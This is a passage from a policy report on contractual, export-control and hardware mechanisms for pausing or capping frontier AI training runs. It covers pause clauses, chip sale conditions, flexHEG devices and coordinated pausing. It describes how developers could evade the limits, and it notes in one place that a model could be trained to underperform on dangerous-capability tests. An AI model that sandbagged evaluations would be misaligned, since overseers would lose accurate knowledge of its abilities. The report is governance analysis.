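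The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issued it, had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), but in November WilmerHale still described it as only proposed.

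The European Union's AI Act places its duties for the largest models on the developer, not on the company that rents out the chips. A separate EU directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic, according to Heim and colleagues. If each chip draws one kilowatt, the example cluster would be 200 times that size. But annual figures for a whole building don't reveal which customer trained a model there. Malaysia plans something closer to a chip register. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

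### Putting the duties into a customer contract

A developer and its provider can agree to most of these duties without waiting for a law. The terms below, including the time limits, are illustrations.

| Duty | Where it has appeared | Possible term in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Egan and Heim; 2024 federal proposal; SB 1047 | The developer states who owns and controls it, and reports changes within ten days |
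| State the purpose | Egan and Heim; SB 1047 | Each order says whether the chips are for training or for serving customers |
| Measure the compute | Heim and colleagues | The provider may use billing, power and network records to estimate total FLOP |
| Check again as use grows | Egan and Heim; SB 1047 | The developer gives 60 days' notice of a run above the threshold, and further notices at 50% and 80% |
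| Report to an outsider | Egan and Heim; 2024 federal proposal | The provider may send listed figures to a named reviewer despite its duty of confidentiality |
| Stop service | Heim and colleagues; SB 1047 | The provider stops training jobs within 24 hours of the reviewer's written decision |

The developer's statement of purpose may be the most useful of these terms, even though the provider can't fully verify it. If a developer declares that it will use the compute only to serve customers and then starts a large training run, it has broken its promise. A court can recognize that breach without deciding whether the model is dangerous, much as AWS could point to posts that Parler admitted were on its site.

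The terms on measuring and reporting would conflict with some existing contracts, such as the one in which OpenAI negotiated limits on what CoreWeave may collect. A KYC law could require the provider to report anyway. Without such a law, the provider needs the developer's permission, so the contract should list which figures the provider may pass on and to whom.

### The confidentiality objection

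Developers have reason to resist know-your-customer rules. A rival can use the size and timing of a training run to estimate when to expect the next model, and several of the largest cloud providers train competing models. Egan and Heim expect the industry to react strongly to any requirement that significantly affects privacy. Foreign customers may also worry about surveillance by the US government. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 it ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts under a surveillance law. If American providers had to report on their customers and foreign providers did not, some customers would probably move to foreign providers.

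The objection is weak for billing records, because the provider already has them and the only new risk is that someone else sees them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect most customers, but it doesn't suit a pause clause, because the reviewer has to know about a large run before anything has gone wrong. It would be better to send every large customer's FLOP total to an independent evaluator and keep it from the provider's own AI teams.

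More detailed measurements call for more caution. Rahman and Tajdari describe their once-a-second readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, data or weights. Much faster recordings could reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and weights. Their own classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. A contract could therefore reduce the risk, though not remove it, by limiting how often the provider takes measurements and requiring it to delete the raw recordings.

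Confidential computing could, in principle, let a developer prove that it had run a particular safety test and got a particular result, without handing over the model. It hides code and data from the provider in a protected area inside the chip, which many modern processors have. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. Such a proof also wouldn't show that the developer had chosen the right test.

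## Conditions on chip sales: what a seller can require after delivery

A company that sells AI chips has less control over their later use than a company that rents them out. The seller no longer owns the chips, so it cannot reclaim them, and in the United States it cannot use its patents to enforce conditions on their use. It can still write conditions into the sales contract, license the software separately, or refuse to supply more chips. When chips go abroad, the US government adds conditions, many of which the seller has to pass on to its customer. The published conditions restrict who may use the chips, where, and for what purpose, but none limits the size of a training run.

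### What a seller gives up

The leading American case is about printer toner cartridges. The printer maker Lexmark sold them at a discount to customers who agreed to use them only once and not pass them on (Snell & Wilmer, *Supreme Court Decision Limits Post-Sale Restrictions by Patent Owners*). Impression Products acquired used cartridges, then refilled and resold them. It had never agreed to Lexmark's terms, so Lexmark sued it for patent infringement rather than breach of contract.

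In 2017 the US Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark, holding that a patent owner who sells an item "exhausts all of its patent rights in that item", whatever restrictions the seller tries to impose and wherever the sale takes place (quoted in Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales*, 2017). The justices voted 8–0 on sales within the United States and 7–1 on sales abroad. According to Midpage's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc* (2017), they rejected *Mallinckrodt v. Medipart*, an earlier appeals court decision that had let patent owners enforce clearly communicated restrictions through patent law.

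Contract law still applies, and the Court accepted that Lexmark's restrictions "may have been clear and enforceable under contract law", as quoted by LESI (2018), an association of licensing professionals. But a contract generally binds only the parties that signed it, whereas a patent owner can sue any infringer. Lexmark could have sued the customers who gave up their empty cartridges, but it would have made little sense to sue thousands of them over a few dollars each.

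AI chips also pass through several companies. Nvidia may sell to a server maker, which sells to a compute provider, which rents capacity to a developer. If Nvidia's contract banned unreviewed training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the ban would bind only the server maker. To reach the developer, Nvidia would need a flow-down term, which each buyer must include in its own customers' contracts. If one company in the chain left it out, Nvidia could sue its own customer but probably not the developer. Nvidia would also struggle to prove a loss, because larger training runs usually mean more chip sales.

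A lease avoids some of these problems. The Supreme Court's reasoning was about sales, and the law professor Jason Rantanen noted that it left open what a company can enforce with its patents when it licenses a product instead of selling it. A lessor doesn't need patents, because it still owns the chips and can demand them back if the customer breaks the lease. But if the lease can end only on default, as with Anthropic's equipment leases, it has to define an oversized training run as a default.

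### Software, support and the next order

Chips need software, which the maker usually licenses rather than sells. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its consumer graphics cards' driver, the program that lets a computer use the card. The new terms banned using the driver in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Buyers owned their cards but could no longer use the driver in a data centre for other work without breaking the licence. This gave companies a reason to buy Nvidia's more expensive data-centre chips.

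Unlike Lexmark's contract, a software licence can bind people who buy the chips second-hand, because everyone who installs the software has to accept it. A chip maker could use one to forbid unreviewed training above a compute threshold. It would still have to find out about the run, and a developer that already had the software could keep using it while the two companies argued. Nvidia's cloud agreement provides some precedent for limiting quantity. It allows limits on "the total amount or duration of use" in promotional offers, though evidently to stop customers from overusing something cheap or free.

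Withholding support would work too slowly to stop a training run. The example cluster of 100,000 chips needs only about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and it could probably run that long without software updates. Refusing the next order would hurt the developer more, since frontier developers keep needing newer chips. But a developer that already has enough chips for its current model might accept the risk of losing future orders. It could also turn to another supplier, such as Google or Amazon, which design their own chips.

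Nvidia has tried renting out computing capacity itself. It committed around $13 billion to rent its own chips back from AWS and other large clouds, then resold some of that capacity to companies such as Amgen and ServiceNow. Demand stayed low, partly because Nvidia charged more than ordinary cloud providers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research*. Nvidia denied reports that it was retreating from the business. A chip maker that rented directly to developers could write a right to suspend access into its contracts, but it would first have to win customers who can choose a provider with fewer conditions.

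### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Export licences give sellers a stronger reason to impose conditions, because they cannot make the sale without one. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wanted American chips, and US officials feared that Chinese companies would use them. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two signed what Microsoft (2024) called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies. They consulted the American and Emirati governments, but those governments had no direct agreement on transferring the technology, according to Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024).

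Microsoft and G42 did not publish the safeguards in their agreement. Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 must check who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese companies train AI models with it. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties of an undisclosed size, enforce them through arbitration in London, and seize G42's assets in many countries. Microsoft can therefore enforce the agreement without relying on Emirati courts or cutting off its customer. A pause clause could use the same remedy against a foreign developer.

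The agreement also requires G42 to follow US regulations as they change. If the US government limited the size of training runs abroad, G42 would probably have to comply under its existing contract. Drafters could copy this term to keep a compute threshold up to date, although a developer might refuse to accept rules that do not yet exist.

Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and other institutions visited G42 in late 2024. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* lists controls that G42 described in documents it shared with them:

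- inspections to check that it is meeting the conditions of US export licences
- notice to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when it is not
- record-keeping and monitoring of computer security
- stricter customer checks, "with particular attention to customers who train frontier models"

The last item is the closest to a rule about large training runs, but it calls for more scrutiny of the customer and sets no maximum. The researchers could not fully verify G42's claims, and the Emirati government paid some of the delegation's travel costs. The researchers also cite press reports that the Microsoft deal bans G42 from using the chips for surveillance and requires it to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments. One G42 executive complained that the company was losing customers to competitors with looser controls. A compute provider that adopted a pause clause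 when its competitors had not would also risk losing customers.

The US government set further conditions in the export licence for a data centre that Microsoft operates in the UAE. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported, from unnamed sources, that the licence bars entry to staff from countries under a US arms embargo and to anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. It also forbids training models for people from the embargoed countries. These conditions would prevent a Chinese company from training models there by renting the chips remotely, but would not limit the size of a model that an American developer could train.

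The licences do limit how many chips Microsoft can ship. Those issued under President Biden let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, and licences approved in September 2025 added the equivalent of 60,400 more, according to Microsoft (2025). An A100 can perform about 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If Microsoft used all of this capacity for one run at 40% utilisation:

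81,900 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The run would take about 113 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Limiting the number of chips therefore slows a frontier run, but a patient developer could still finish it.

### The later Gulf approvals

In November 2025 the US government approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi company. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not give the details, so other companies cannot copy the requirements and outsiders cannot assess them. The Middle East Institute, a think tank, has urged the department to publish them.

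In July 2026, the US relaxed its export controls so that G42, its cloud business Core42 and several American companies no longer need licences for AI chips in the UAE (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The two Emirati companies will lose this access on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls*, 2026). The rule doesn't specify what becoming a US company would involve. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a requirement and did not know how seriously to take it (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026).

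An expiry date gives the government regular leverage over a buyer that wants more chips. The government could ask for a new condition at each renewal, such as notice of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. But as with G42's ownership, a buyer can't easily tell what a vague condition requires.

### Selling the H200 to China

The most detailed public conditions apply to chip sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there. The bureau now considers each application individually if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions.

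The exporter must describe the Chinese buyer's customer checks and physical security. It must also list any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are based there. Military users and companies on US restricted lists may not use the chips, even remotely. Total sales of a chip to China and Macau, measured by processing performance, may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers.

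If the buyer rents out the chips, further conditions cover the models that its customers train. Neither the buyer nor its customer may pass the weights to anyone the exporter did not name in the application, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give a banned user remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Unusually, these conditions still apply after the training run has ended. A pause clause could similarly forbid a developer to release or transfer weights from a run that broke the compute threshold. The developer would then gain less by ignoring the pause and finishing the model.

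The exporter must also have an independent laboratory in the United States test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the sale beyond its testing fee. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time, which suspends the easier licensing policy for the laboratory's clients until they choose a new one. The laboratory only checks that the chips match their description, but similar rules would suit a reviewer who has to judge a training run. The reviewer could be barred from owning shares in the developer or provider, and a third party could have the power to remove a reviewer who became too lenient.

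ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) warns exporters that certifying this information is risky because much of it comes from the Chinese buyer. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the sale. A company could also lose the right to export.

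### Duties that stay with the chips

The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers large amounts of capacity rented to Chinese and other restricted companies. Under the rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A seller that ships chips without a licence must warn the buyer of this possible requirement and tell it to follow the agency's guidance on customer checks.

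This is a flow-down duty with the force of law. Lexmark could not bind a stranger who acquired its used cartridges, but the rule binds companies that hold the chips after export, including foreign ones, as WilmerHale explains. A provider cannot avoid a limit by spreading the capacity over several linked data centres, according to Holland & Knight. A Chinese company also cannot avoid the rule by having an intermediary from another country train the model. A pause clause needs equivalent provisions, because a developer could split a run between sites or have an affiliate train the model.

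| Source of the conditions | Customer checks | Reporting and audits | Limits on remote users | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | G42 identifies who uses the technology | Not public | Chinese companies may not train models | Financial penalties through arbitration in London |
| Microsoft's UAE export licence, 2024 | Microsoft keeps out staff from embargoed countries | Full licence not public; G42 lists inspections and notices to BIS among its licence duties | No training for people from embargoed countries | Export-control penalties |
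| H200 rule, January 2026 | The exporter submits the buyer's procedures | Laboratory tests; BIS checks the certifications | Listed users only for some countries; no military users | Export-control penalties |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | The seller obtains details of the data centre's checks | Records of the checks; monthly reports from US-based recipients in five countries | A licence is needed above a set capacity for restricted companies | Export-control penalties |

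### The Chip Security Act

Sellers can impose conditions on a chip's location only if they can find out where it is. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they leave the United States or move between foreign countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that, a week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

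The bill had not become law by mid-July 2026. According to an article that Senator Banks's office republished as *Tech* (2026), senators planned to include it in an amendment to the annual defence bill, but the defence bill's fate was uncertain.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several acceptable methods, including periodic on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and messages between a chip and a trusted server at a known location. The last method works because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A chip in Beijing would need at least about 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, some 4,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves less, because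 a poor connection can also cause a delay.

An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have given the department a year to introduce the requirement and would also have made exporters report to it. Neither duty concerns what the chips compute. An audit could count the chips in a building but would not show whether a training run was under way. The bill also deals with exported chips, so it would not cover a run in Memphis or Texas on chips that had never left the country. Requiring hardware to limit its own computing would be different and much more demanding.

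### Nvidia's guarantees to cloud companies

In 2026 Nvidia offered to take on some of its customers' financial risk and, in return, reportedly asked for a say in whom those customers served. It had already made a similar promise to CoreWeave but let CoreWeave choose its own customers. Under a $6.3 billion order from September 2025, Nvidia must buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032. CoreWeave first sells what it can to its own customers, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*.

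On 1 July 2026 Nvidia announced a broader programme for smaller cloud companies. Nvidia would sell them chips, rent back any capacity they could not resell, and collect a share of the revenue. PYMNTS, a financial news site, reports that this share could be 50% of revenue above a threshold and that Sharon AI and Firmus Technologies were early participants.

Less than two months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused the programme. Nvidia had told some customers that they could rent out the chips only to clients it had approved, according to a news-agency account carried by the American radio station WDEZ. It also preferred that they split the capacity among several smaller AI companies rather than give it all to one large customer, according to The Next Web (2026). Some partners disliked the restrictions, and Nvidia employees worried about antitrust scrutiny and about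 how far the company could dictate its customers' business.

Nvidia announced the programme as a way to give start-ups, research organisations and regional AI companies access to compute. It told investors in late August that the revenue-sharing model could bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term, according to Business Today's *Nvidia pauses revenue sharing deals with AI cloud firms amid scrutiny* (2026).

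The preference for smaller customers would have restricted training runs indirectly. If a provider divided the example cluster equally among five developers, each would have 20,000 chips and need about 145 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. But the reported terms set no FLOP limit, and one developer could still have rented similar shares from several providers. Nvidia apparently wanted a wider customer base for its chips. If it also wanted to review large runs, it could require cloud companies to notify it of them as a condition of approval. A company that needs the guarantee to borrow money has a strong reason to agree.

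Nvidia has even more leverage in larger deals. Business Today reports that it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease a data centre. A guarantor can demand conditions before it signs, but afterwards it usually cannot withdraw just because the tenant has broken a promise, since the landlord relies on the guarantee. Any duty to report or pause training would therefore need its own remedy, such as a higher fee.

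### Adding a limit on training

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It restricted where a developer could send a finished model but did not limit how large a model it could train. The rule also capped how much processing power some buyers could import in a year without a licence, and according to JD Supra, they had to notify BIS when they reached the cap. BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the remote-access rule formally ended it in November 2026.

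A seller that wanted to limit training would find it easiest to start with the number of chips. To complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 chips of the kind in the example cluster:

10^26 ÷ (90 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 32,000

Export rules measure capacity in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. At 16 bits, each of these chips has a TPP of 16,000, so 32,000 of them have a combined TPP of about 510 million. The remote-access rule applies above 12 million, about one forty-third of that total. A seller could therefore require reports only from buyers with more than 500 million TPP and exempt most of its customers.

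The seller's condition would also have to appear in the provider's contract with the developer, because the seller doesn't know how many hours the chips run or which model they run. The provider would add up the FLOP, report large runs, and promise the seller that it would stop any run the reviewer had not approved. If the provider failed to do so, the seller could delay its next delivery or collect a penalty fixed in the contract. This would give the provider a reason to enforce a pause against an important customer, which it might otherwise avoid doing.

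A developer could still train on its own chips, as Google does, on chips from a company that imposed no such condition, or on chips that it or its provider had bought before the condition existed. An export licence would not close these gaps, because it doesn't govern an American company training in the United States on chips that stay there. The seller would also have to ask for a term that could reduce its own sales. Even with billions of dollars in expected revenue as a reason to control who rented its chips, Nvidia paused the programme within two months.

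## Hardware that would enforce a compute limit

A compute provider or chip seller that has promised to stop a customer's training run may break that promise, because it would lose revenue and the customer might sue. Some researchers want to build the limit into the chips instead, so that a run halts at an agreed number of FLOP even if the companies no longer want it to. The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A developer could use it to limit its own training for a fixed period and prove to a rival that it had done so. The hardware could count operations and stop a run, but people would still have to judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough. As of April 2026, the operation counting still needed years of development.

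### The parts of the device

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part report for the British government research agency ARIA, introduces the design. A sealed, tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip, or a small group of chips, together with a second, simpler processor called the guarantee processor. Data and instructions would have to pass through the guarantee processor to reach the AI chip, so the guarantee processor could record the chip's work and block it. The design would be open source so that rival companies and governments could check it for hidden surveillance or off-switches.

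If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would make the device erase its secret keys. It needs one of these keys to sign statements about its work, so nobody would accept its statements afterward. The device could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), an enclosure that shows visible traces of tampering is enough when a developer only wants to prove what its chips have already done. A promise about future training requires the device to disable the chip before a break-in succeeds, because a developer that no longer minded getting caught could otherwise break the enclosure and train without the limit.

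### Checking a limit during training

A frontier run uses many thousands of chips, so the devices would have to add up the work of the whole cluster as it runs. Petrie and Aarne propose this method:

1. Each chip restarts with empty memory, and its guarantee processor sets a counter to zero.
2. The guarantee processor counts the operations that its own chip performs.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a list of every chip that contributed to the data, with a count for each.
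4. The receiving processor merges this list into its own and keeps the higher count for any chip that appears on both.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the 3,000 reported by the second to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. For the example cluster of 100,000 chips, the list of counts would take up only about 3 megabytes.

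The guarantee processor would compare the run's total compute with the limit and block any operation that would exceed it, including merging the results of two smaller runs.

A developer might try to reset the count by saving a partly trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the device could accept large amounts of outside data only after an auditor had inspected it or after a long delay. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by repeatedly resetting the count.

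A developer could train several models separately and combine them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable model. This would be harder to catch because the devices would have no straightforward way to detect that the models belonged together. Petrie and colleagues expect that keeping each model small would still limit the whole system's capabilities.

### A contract built from binding commitments

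In what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, the owner of the chips chooses a rule and a fixed period. During that period, even the owner can't remove the rule. The devices produce signed statements that let other parties confirm the rule is in force.

Two developers could base a contract on such commitments. Suppose each owns a cluster like the one in the example, with a guarantee processor for every chip. They might agree that:

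- from 1 January to 31 December, neither will use more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train any one model
- each will set this limit on all its chips and give the other the signed statements that prove it
- the devices will encrypt model weights so that only chips under the same limit can load them
- by 1 October, each will either renew its commitment for another twelve months or tell the other that it won't

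Each cluster could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so without the contract either developer could train a model with more than four times the agreed compute. The encryption would stop a developer from copying a checkpoint to another cloud and continuing the training there. But the developer also could not serve its finished models on ordinary rented chips, and that restriction could be expensive.

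Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing early so that the other party gets some warning if a commitment is about to lapse. Here the warning would be three months, and both developers would be released from their commitments on the same day. Either could still train a model up to the limit in December and continue in January, so the contract should separately forbid that.

Neither developer would want to commit first, so they could take turns. One would commit 10,000 chips, the other would match it, and they would continue until they had committed both clusters. The gap between their commitments would never exceed 10,000 chips.

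A binding commitment would also make it harder to drop a pause clause quietly. A developer and its provider could still rewrite their contract, but the chips would keep enforcing the limit until the period ended. For rules without an end date, Petrie and Aarne propose that the devices accept a change only if enough named parties have signed it. An outside evaluator could be one of those parties.

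The drawback is that an honest developer couldn't get out either, even if the other developer found a way around its own devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider this danger in agreements between states. They conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if the devices only verified compliance, because each side could respond to a breach at once. Two developers could reduce the danger by making shorter commitments and renewing them more often, though each would then get less warning that the other was leaving.

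A developer willing to break the contract openly could also start a new run on chips without the device. The contract would therefore still need an ordinary promise not to train elsewhere, and a court or arbitrator to enforce it. Rivals that agree to limit their training would also have to consider competition law.

### Which parts of a pause clause the hardware could carry out

| Part of the clause | What the device could do | What people would have to do |
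|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Count FLOP and compare the total with the limit | Choose the limit and decide which work counts |
| Information | Sign a statement that a run stayed under the limit, without revealing its exact size | Report plans, incidents and safety work that the chips don't record |
| Reviewer | Run a fixed test and record the score | Judge whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| Required action | Block further training | Decide what other work may continue |
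| Condition for resuming | Accept a signed approval | Decide whether to give it |
| Remedy | Disable a chip after tampering | Settle compensation and deal with training on other chips |

The device could do part of a reviewer's work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities at regular intervals and blocking further training if it scored too high. It could also hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the tester, as researchers have shown in a prototype using existing security features. But a developer could train its model to do badly on such tests, and Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. They also doubt that anyone can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a device to check them.

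An evaluator would therefore have to decide whether training may continue and send the chips a cryptographic licence with an expiry date. The chips would stop training without a valid licence, so their owner would gain nothing by blocking it. A stop signal wouldn't work, because the owner controls what information reaches the chips and could block the signal. Training would also stop if the evaluator missed its deadline, so the rule should let the developer keep serving customers in the meantime.

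### The compute pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would apply to everyone, whereas a binding commitment limits only the companies that choose to make one. Regulators would set a FLOP limit for training and revise it regularly.

Chipmakers would have to build in the limits, register their factories, and report how many chips they made and who bought them. They would give each chip a cryptographic identity so regulators could track it, and would need a licence to produce more than a set number of chips. Cloud providers would run know-your-customer checks and refuse to supply compute above the threshold to anyone they hadn't approved. Governments would write these duties into law, inspect factories and data centres, control exports and punish violations. They would also need to create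 an international body to coordinate the work.

Al Ramiah and colleagues say that flexHEGs need significant research, so they also suggest measures that could come sooner. One is offline licensing, in which a firmware update would limit how many operations an existing chip could perform before its owner needed a new licence. They cite an estimate that this could be ready within a year. Intel already uses firmware to activate extra features on some of its processors after sale. Even without a treaty, a chip seller could keep some control after delivery by including licence renewals in its sales contract. But a well-funded owner might tamper with the firmware or forge licences.

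Another measure would restrict how many chips can work together at high speed. This restriction is becoming less useful because Google DeepMind researchers have shown that large-scale training can work with about one-hundredth of the connection speed it used to need. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that developers could also evade several of these limits by splitting a training run into smaller tasks.

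### How far the technology has come

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gave on-chip FLOP metering the second-lowest of its four feasibility ratings, which is for plausible ideas that lack a working prototype. Nvidia's H100 chips already count FLOP, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging. The counters might be adequate for a cooperative customer but would be weak against one that wanted to cheat. An early flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in detail, which is much simpler than controlling everything that enters the chip.

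Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unrealistic. They estimated that new chips with the device built in would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier development. If a chipmaker started building them in December 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding the device to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the network card that connects them, might take only two to four years if the device were easy to fit.

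Money is a smaller obstacle than time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. By comparison, Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. Their rough guess is that data centres could tolerate a 1–2% increase in total costs in ordinary circumstances, or 5% if regulation required it.

It is unclear how well the enclosures would resist tampering. The best existing ones are very difficult to defeat, but Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat them. AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small security processors these enclosures usually protect, because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat and needs air or liquid cooling. A contract between two companies in the same country could use weaker protection than a treaty would need, since neither company could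 easily hide a large effort to break into thousands of devices.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. The paper compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models came to need less compute. Satellites can reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed for the example cluster, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

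A contract between two leading developers has to deal mainly with ordinary chips that they own or rent openly. Aarne and Petrie suggest registering such chips, adding the device to some of them and inspecting the rest. The developers could do the same by listing every chip in the contract and letting an inspector visit. Location checks could help show that nobody had moved the chips.

### Who controls the rules

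Whoever can change the rules on every AI chip gains power over everyone who uses one. A government could use that power to hold back foreign companies, and a group of established developers could use it to keep out newcomers. Licences are especially open to abuse because the issuer can approve one customer and refuse another.

Aarne and Petrie accept that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse" and propose several protections. Rule changes would need the consent of several states, and small clusters could keep running whatever the rules said. Only specialised AI chips would carry the enforcement device, not phones or laptops. If the devices only verified compliance, users would know what they were proving and could refuse. Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments would build such a system only if they thought AI was as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case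 they would impose some oversight anyway. FlexHEGs could make that oversight more private and give more countries a say in it.

Requiring several states to agree would protect users against one government acting alone, but not against governments acting together. The best safeguard would be a permanent ban on certain kinds of future rule, but Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible in early versions. Even if it were, they see little guarantee that the rule-makers would choose to limit themselves.

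Binding commitments largely avoid the problem, because the owner of the chips chooses the rule and the rule expires. But the choice may not be entirely free, since a chip seller or cloud company with more customers than it can supply could refuse to serve a developer that hadn't made the commitment it wanted.

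## Agreements between developers to pause, and competition law

If two developers promised each other to limit their training, whether in writing or through hardware in their chips, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back their own products, which American antitrust law usually treats as illegal. But a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead, so it has more reason to pause if it knows its rivals will too. A private agreement to pause together would carry considerable antitrust risk, and so might a compute provider's pause clause if the provider put it in several rivals' contracts. A law requiring all developers to pause would remove that risk.

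### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which one developer's dangerous model would make its rivals stop too. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a legal analysis of cooperation between AI companies, lists its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
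2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and the developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

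A failed test triggers the pause, but a contract could use a compute threshold to decide when the tests take place. Compute could also help define a "similar" model, a term that any developer with an expensive run under way would want to read narrowly. For example, the contract could cover every model trained with at least half the compute of the one that failed. That rule would be easy to apply, but it would miss a developer whose better algorithms reached the same capability with less than half the compute.

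Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What triggers a pause | How rivals find out | When work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | A failed test, if the developer chooses to act on it | Nobody has promised to tell them | Each developer decides |
| Pausing agreement | A failed test by a third party, which the developers have agreed by contract to commission | The developer must notify the others that signed | When the developer reaches the agreed safety thresholds |
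| Shared auditor | A failed test by an auditor that each developer has hired separately | The auditor notifies them | When the developer reaches the safety thresholds, probably as judged by the auditor |
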